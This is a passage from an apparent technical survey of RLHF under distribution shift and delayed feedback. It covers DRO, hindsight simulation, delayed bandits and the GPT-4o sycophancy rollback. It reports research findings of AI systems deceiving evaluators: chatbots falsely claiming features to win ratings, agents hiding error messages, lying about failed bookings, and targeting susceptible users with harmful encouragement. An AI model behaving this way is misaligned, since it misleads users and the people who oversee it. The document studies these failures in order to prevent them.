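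The researchers retrained after every 100,000 samples and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy each time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. Pythia-1B's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary RLHF and 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs. Pythia-6.9B improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the data and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

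A comparison on Pythia-1B suggests that the weights were not the main reason. Each row is a single training run.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| With part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| With the KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for most of the improvement. Raw weights vary widely between long answers, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a millionfold difference to 1.4% and leaves the weights nearly equal. The experiments therefore mostly support training in stages rather than the exact weighting that the theory covers. The method also requires the probability of every training answer under the policy that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

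### Training for the worst plausible shift

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, prepares for a shift without knowing which one will come. It minimizes the loss on the worst distribution Q within some set U around the training data P:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in U(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta)\big]$$

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from English speakers, with an average loss of 0.3, and 20% from Spanish speakers, with an average loss of 0.9. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, which is 0.42 here. If the set allows a fifth of the total weight to move, the worst mixture is 60% English and 40% Spanish, with a loss of 0.54. Training to minimize this worst-case loss gives more weight to the Spanish speakers' comparisons.

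The choice of set determines which changes a method protects against. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the mix of prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in preferences, using two kinds of set. A KL set allows changes to the weights on existing comparisons, while a Wasserstein set also allows small movements to similar examples. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a different mix of annotators, biased data selection and drift over time as the usual reasons for such changes. DPO-PRO applies a lighter version of the idea to the preference labels alone.

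Both robust forms of DPO did better than plain DPO when the training and test rewards differed. However, their guarantee is weak because the estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

DRO suits external shifts, such as new users or changing tastes. It handles policy shift poorly, because the policy's answers can move well outside any set drawn around the original data. A KL set in particular gives no weight to kinds of answers missing from the dataset, so in the length example it would not include a 500-word answer. Widening the set protects against more shifts but tends to lower average performance.

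*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions systematically wrong labels as another limitation. Random flips can also cause trouble, because DRO's worst-case distribution concentrates on high-loss comparisons, and a flipped label on an easy pair has one of the highest losses in the dataset. DRO can therefore give extra weight to the labels that R³M is designed to discount.

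## Shopping advice rated before the buyer knows the result

New labels on a policy's latest answers help only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Raters often can't yet judge advice, because its value depends on what happens after someone follows it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this problem with shopping chatbots in *RLHS* (2025). In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has to ask the chatbot about three options. Option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, and its listing gives no resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. Another chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome of the purchase was known recommended C.

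### Two ways to value the same advice

A customer who rates advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just supplied most of the material for that prediction. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects judgments at the same stage. Liang and colleagues call the customer's prediction the foresight value and contrast it with a hindsight value. In simplified notation:

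$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here s is the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U is the utility the customer can expect in state s when acting on z. The foresight value averages U over the customer's beliefs b, which depend on z. The hindsight value averages U over the probabilities P from a world model, a separate predictor of outcomes that uses its own information w. The advice affects U in both formulas because it influences what the customer buys, but it affects the beliefs used to judge the purchase only in the foresight formula.

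Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the store has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot admits that no television has 8K, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it lies and the customer buys a television, 95% convinced that it has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight values therefore rewards the chatbot for lying.

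The hindsight value is protected because the chatbot's words can't change the outcome shown to the rater. A late rating from someone who still believed the chatbot's lie would be no better than an early one. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore has a language model simulate the outcome, and the chatbot's claims can be left out of that model's prompt. Simulation also avoids making real people live with bad advice just to collect their ratings.

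### A market of simulated customers

Each round of the shopping task draws one of ten product categories and three options, each with a price and eight features marked present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this. The customer has one absolute requirement. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so in the television example C scores 1 and A scores 0.77.

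Llama-3.1-70B, an open model larger than the ones being trained, supplied the training feedback in place of humans. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as judge. As the customer, it talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store that had served it better. With immediate feedback, it based this choice on the conversations alone. With partial hindsight, it was first shown whether the item it had bought met the requirement, and with oracle hindsight, it was shown everything. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons per task and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

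The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of conversations ended in an unsuitable purchase. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. PPO, which kept optimizing new answers against the faulty reward, did more damage than DPO.

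Training with immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses. The shopping models also differed on tests unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before the shopping training, 50% after training with immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight gave larger gains on some other tests, but on this one it mainly avoided the drop that came with immediate feedback.

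### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant faced one of ten shopping scenarios, and ten people per scenario used each chatbot. They received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned afterward whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers measured buyer's regret by whether buyers returned the product.

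| Chatbot trained with | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Buyer's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, about a third of the standard error of the difference, so a company that looked only at these ratings would have found no reason to prefer either chatbot. After customers learned the results, the gap was more than a full point. Liang and colleagues also found that a customer's immediate rating correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the RLHF chatbot, presumably because customers who had been told the truth could judge what they were getting.

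RLHS had a consistent advantage across scenarios, and among these participants it was far too large to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility). But the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence about shopping in general, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance and the study therefore sampled many shoppers but only ten situations. Participants also spent only about five minutes on the task, had no money at stake and learned the result at once.

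The study also tested only the finished chatbots. The training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, so we don't know whether human hindsight ratings would train an equally good chatbot. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the model every time. This is limited evidence, because a model that agrees with the majority 74% of the time would still match it on all ten scenarios in about one of every 20 such checks.

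### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model is good enough, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B, the model in training, simulate the outcomes in place of the model ten times its size. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 with the smaller simulator, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate feedback, so the smaller simulator kept over 90% of the larger one's improvement over immediate feedback.

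The argument works well for random errors. If the simulator is right more than half the time and its errors are equally likely for every product, those errors weaken the signal without reversing the order, as random label flips do.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K. The chatbot can't change that assumption, but it can steer customers toward those televisions, and training rewards it for doing so. If a false claim persuades a customer to buy one, training rewards the false claim too. An independent simulator removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator about a given purchase, but the chatbot still has an incentive to find purchases that the simulator overrates.

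The accompanying theorem does not address simulator error. It bounds the error from showing the evaluator only N steps of the future, which is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. Longer hindsight helps by this reasoning, provided that the future shown is the right one.

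The right outcome was easy to show in the artificial market because the simulator only had to establish whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting whether a customer will still like a television in a year, or whether a career change will work out, is much harder. Outcomes are also noisy, since sound investment advice can lose money. Unlike real life, a simulator can draw many possible futures for the same advice and average them.

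Liang and colleagues also report a failure with a different cause. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950, and option B had them for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A qualified, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the simulated outcome looked fine, but the customer had overpaid by $180. Under partial hindsight, the evaluator learns nothing about the products the customer didn't buy, so it could not see the mistake.

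### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes evaluators with this kind of blind spot. The evaluator judges past events but sees only a partial record, such as a log file, and fills in the rest from prior beliefs. Standard RLHF then learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator, and DPO has the same problem.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Successful installations still appear in the log. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure. A visible failure then scores −5 and a hidden one −0.5. Suppressing errors therefore removes most of the penalty for failures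 without reducing the agent's credit for successes.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. For example, an agent might print a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation worked, because the evaluator doubts installations that print nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

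If the evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, training could use the ratings to infer the evaluator's values. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Even unlimited ratings can fit more than one set of values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't show how much the evaluator would mind that. When the ratings do determine the values, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

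Hindsight and full observation therefore solve different problems. A buyer who knows every past step of a transaction can still mispredict its result, and living with that result for years may not reveal that a cheaper model was available.

### What waiting costs a learner

The obvious alternative to simulation is to wait for real outcomes. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much waiting increases regret in online learning, where a system chooses, receives feedback and chooses again. Regret is the system's total loss minus the loss it would have had by always making the best fixed choice.

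How much the learner loses depends on whether outcomes are random or adversarial. Outcomes are random if each option has a fixed distribution of results, and adversarial if they can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. A market in which prices and tastes keep changing may behave much like the adversarial case, even if no one is trying to defeat the learner.

For random outcomes, the order of results doesn't matter, and a result from last week's use of an option is as informative as one from today's. The learner can queue results as they arrive and feed them to an ordinary algorithm. The only extra loss comes from choices made while results are outstanding:

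$$\text{regret with delay} \le \text{regret without delay} + \sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i$$

Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for option i at any time. With two options, one worse by 0.5, and at most 99 results outstanding, the delay adds at most about 50 to the total, however long learning continues.

For adversarial outcomes, the order does matter. Joulani and colleagues' method runs separate copies of the learner and reuses a copy only after its previous result has arrived. A constant delay of 99 rounds requires 100 copies, each of which learns from a hundredth of the data. If regret without delay were √n after n rounds, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds. With the delay, each copy handles 100 rounds and has a regret of 10, so the total is 1,000, ten times as much. Over a million rounds, the delay also multiplies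 regret by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000.

These are upper bounds for particular algorithms. The only proof that no algorithm can do better is for learners that see the results of every option, including those they did not choose, whereas a shopping chatbot gets feedback only on the television the customer bought.

Having more users doesn't shorten the wait for results. A service that makes a million recommendations a day and judges each one after 60 days has about 60 million awaiting judgment, all made before any of their results came in.

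### Early signs of a late result

Most outcomes can be partly observed before the final day. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses these early observations to recommend podcasts on Spotify. (In a bandit problem, a learner sees results only for the options it picks, as with a row of slot machines.) The paper measures success by the number of days on which a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The full count for a new show therefore takes two months, but a listener's returns on days two, three and five already provide a good deal of information about it.

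The method learns from earlier shows how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. It then starts with a forecast for a new show and corrects it as each day's data arrive. In a simplified version with a single early signal, the update is

$$\text{new forecast} = \text{old forecast} + \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{early}, \text{final})}{\text{Var}(\text{early}) + \text{noise}/M}\,\big(\text{observed} - \text{expected}\big)$$

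The covariance and variance describe differences between past shows, and M is the number of listeners observed. Suppose the covariance is 0.25, the variance is 0.1, and listeners return on an average of 0.5 more days than expected in the first week. If the audience is very large, the noise term is close to zero and the forecast rises by about (0.25 / 0.1) × 0.5 = 1.25 days. If the audience is small enough that the noise term is 0.1, the forecast rises by half as much.

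The system keeps a range of uncertainty around each forecast. To choose a show, it draws a random value from every show's range and recommends the show with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling. Shows with uncertain forecasts are still recommended occasionally, and a show that is clearly failing stops being recommended long before day 60.

With enough listeners, data from the first eight days explained half of the variance in how well shows kept their audience, and data from the first month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated half a year of recommendations for 200 new shows. A system that waited for complete results had no data to guide its choices for two months. One that used only whether listeners returned the next day started well but settled on mediocre shows and kept recommending them. The system that used every signal as it arrived performed most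 like a hypothetical one that received all 59 days of data immediately.

In *Impatient Bandits*, a follow-up with the same short title, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on past data. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied disagreement between raters.) Without the relationships learned from earlier shows, the method did about as badly as waiting for complete results. They also report a two-month trial on Spotify with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default score. For recently released shows, using the early signals raised discoveries per recommendation by nearly 30% and later listening by over 50%. Across all shows, minutes of later listening rose by over 10%, but discoveries fell slightly. Spotify now uses the method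 for everyone, although the version in the trial ranked shows by their forecasts and did not deliberately explore.

Podcasts suit this approach unusually well because the early signal is part of the final result. A listener's return on day three counts toward the total. A star rating at the end of a sales conversation is also an early signal, but it isn't part of the final result, such as whether the television has 8K. Training can also remove the relationship between the rating and the result. A developer might find that happy customers of an honest chatbot usually end up with good purchases, then train on happiness and get a chatbot whose customers' happiness is unrelated to the quality of their purchases, as appeared to be the case in the human study. Developers therefore need to check an early proxy regularly against completed outcomes from the current system.

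### Comparisons that arrive late or never

When feedback is delayed, a missing response can also be mistaken for a preference. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) gives the example of a customer viewing product A when the store suggests product B. Until the customer switches, the data appear to show a preference for A, even if the customer is still deciding. The paper cites an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which 35% of responses arrived within an hour and half within a day, while 13% took more than two weeks.

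If 60% of customers prefer B but only half of their switches have arrived after a day, the store sees 30% choosing B and concludes that A is better. Dividing by the fraction that has arrived gives the correct figure, 0.30/0.5 = 60%. One of Yi and colleagues' algorithms makes this correction using the full distribution of delays, and another needs only the average delay.

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to options described by features, which lets the learner generalize from one comparison to another. The paper sets a deadline M and assumes that a known share ρ of responses arrives by then. In its loss, a switch that arrives by the deadline counts as 1/ρ votes for B. If ρ is 0.5, the switch counts as two votes for B and minus one for A, while silence counts as one vote for A. The errors then cancel on average, much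 as they do in robust DPO.

Their bound on the learner's regret grows in proportion to M/ρ. With the Criteo figures, a one-day deadline gives 1/0.5 = 2 and a two-week deadline gives 14/0.87 ≈ 16, so the bound is lower for the shorter deadline. Choosing the shorter deadline is safe only if late responses resemble early ones, which both papers assume. Yi and colleagues note that people may hesitate longer over close calls. The difference between early and late responses could be larger with product reviews, because a buyer whose television arrives broken complains the same day, while one whose television fails after a year can't report the failure until then.

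These corrections recover an opinion that the customer was slow to express. They can't make the opinion itself better informed, which is the purpose of collecting ratings after the customer knows the result.

### Asking the same person twice

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting an immediate and a later rating from the same user. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts the user to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a topic such as shopping or travel. When a related email, such as a booking confirmation, later appears in the user's Gmail, BITE shows the original conversation and prompts the user to rate it again. It can also request permission to share the user's browsing history from between the two ratings.

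Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed between the two ratings in 40 conversations, falling in 32 of them. One participant had repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

The proposal is more convincing than the data. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant fall, and only barely (p = 0.045). The result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. Over two thirds of the conversations were about homework. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, although the answers had not changed. Some users may have found the text harder to follow when they tried to use it, but being asked to reconsider could also have made them more critical.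 One participant said the repeated surveys had made them warier of flattering answers. A control group that received the second question at a random time would help separate these effects. Nobody has yet trained a model on ratings from BITE.

### Which answer deserves the credit

Even a reliable late rating can be hard to trace back to a particular answer, a problem known as credit assignment. One BITE participant took attractions and hotels from a chatbot's travel plan, rearranged the schedule and looked up prices elsewhere. If the trip went badly, the cause could be the plan, the participant's changes or the weather. Gebreegziabher and colleagues stress that the email that triggers BITE's second question is not evidence that the advice caused anything. A resolved forecast is easier to score because the outcome shows whether that one prediction was right.

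Spotify's trial credited a recommendation with later listening only if the user discovered the show by clicking on it. If a user saw the recommendation and searched for the show the next day, the recommendation got no credit. The trial could tolerate such errors because it assigned users at random to the old or the new system, so most of the errors affected both groups alike. Random assignment can also show which of two chatbots leads to better purchases, without anyone having to explain any single purchase. But it gives only one comparison between whole systems, and training requires thousands of comparisons between answers.

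Late feedback also requires more data. Suppose a better chatbot raises the share of customers who are still satisfied after a month only from 50% to 55%, because much else affects their satisfaction. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 1,600 completed outcomes for each chatbot. If the same change raised positive immediate ratings from 50% to 70%, about 90 ratings for each chatbot would be enough, and they would arrive the same day. A developer in a hurry will prefer the immediate ratings, even if they reflect claims about the product that turn out to be false.

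It makes sense to train on simulated outcomes or early signals, which are plentiful, and to use the scarce real outcomes to check them. Spotify's method already does this, using completed listening histories to set the weight of each early signal. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to follow up with a random sample of customers months later and compare their experience with the simulator's predictions. The sample has to be random because customers who volunteer a late opinion are likely to be those with a complaint.

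## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and had withdrawn it by April 29. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Part of the model's training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, which users usually give before they know how the advice turns out.

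### From release to rollback

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and watched how people used the model for the next two days. By Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

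The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). OpenAI already trained its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

A new signal can change a model's behavior a lot even with a small weight. OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, so suppose that a candid answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the older signals combined, but 1 lower on the votes. If the votes carry 10% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. If they carry 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. With β at 0.05 and two answers that start out equally likely, raising the votes' weight from 10% to 20%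 cuts the share of candid answers from 83% to 31%.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

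The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would do well on it.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

The dates, the added reward and the test results are documented, but the cause is less certain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, states without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

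Neither account describes retraining the model without the votes, which would have shown how much they contributed to the sycophancy. The incident is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's checks could miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused it.

### How much people reward agreement

Researchers suspected that raters reward agreement even before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently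 among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Agreement is often the right response, but that analysis did not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other answer.

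| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gaps are small on average, and many come from cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

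ChatGPT users, like Arena users, vote on answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest under this arrangement. A user with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, while an independent rater may not share the mistake.

People also rate agreement highly when they ask about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The paper's headline result is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be a difference in percentage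 points, since it matches the average of the results on the three datasets (48, 51 and 47) and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Those who met endorsement were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who met disapproval. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. The design had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Either way, a reward based on votes would favor the endorsing answers.

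### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A bias of a few percentage points in the data can become much larger in the model. Suppose that when the user is wrong, raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap between the two answers is only 0.20, but RLHF's ideal policy turns that gap into far more agreement when the KL penalty is weak.

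| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues derive the general rule. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the change in that share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}$$

where each m is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, which is why the top row of the table rises slowly at first.

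The rule averages an exponential of the score, so a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% are charming enough to score 2. Correcting answers then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.02. Starting from an even split, training with β at 1 lowers agreement to 39%, but training with β at 0.25 raises it to 81%. A developer who tested only the milder optimization, with β at 1, would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

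Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Whether stronger optimization makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of questions.

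Results from real training runs are mixed for the same reason. Answers that Sharma and colleagues selected with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and gave warmer reviews to writing that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

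Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured amplification directly, with an AI judge supplying the reward. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, and had a language model write two rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. They then trained small Llama models on the rubrics. The gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained on opposite rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The effect was modest, but by the end all 20 pairs showed a gap in the same direction, whereas 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions.

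Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the bias exactly. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. To apply it, a developer needs a detector that recognizes both false claims and subtle agreement with them, and the model may learn to give answers that the detector misses. They have not tested their correction on a trained policy.

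### Different answers for susceptible users

An average rate of sycophancy can also hide which users receive it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated votes from language models that played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than preference pairs.

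The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky actions. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful habits in the therapy conversations and endorsed extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked being told about errors.

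The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Each user's background text gave clues to their character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% doesn't prevent this because RLHF's ideal policy optimizes the answer to each prompt separately, so different users' preferences don't conflict if the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking. Having fewer susceptible users only gives the chatbot fewer examples of them to learn from.

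Standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

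All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers built them to have exploitable weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows what training will do if such users exist and reveal themselves, but it doesn't measure how common they are. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the GPT-4o update singled out particular users.

### What complaints can teach a model

User feedback costs almost nothing to collect, covers the tasks people bring to a chatbot, and reveals failures that hired raters would not think to test for. Even after withdrawing the update, OpenAI described user votes as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

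Votes are only a small part of this feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users give explicit ratings and that these users often hold extreme opinions. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied delayed comparisons.) Many more users reveal their opinion by correcting the chatbot or asking it to try again. In a dataset of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, a GPT-4-based labeling method found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%.

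DRIFT builds preference pairs from the complaints. The rejected answer is the one that annoyed the user, and the preferred answer is a new one that the model in training generates from the whole conversation, including the complaint. DRIFT then trains the model on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process with fresh answers from the improved model. A short warm-up uses 491 conversations in which a revised answer satisfied a previously dissatisfied user.

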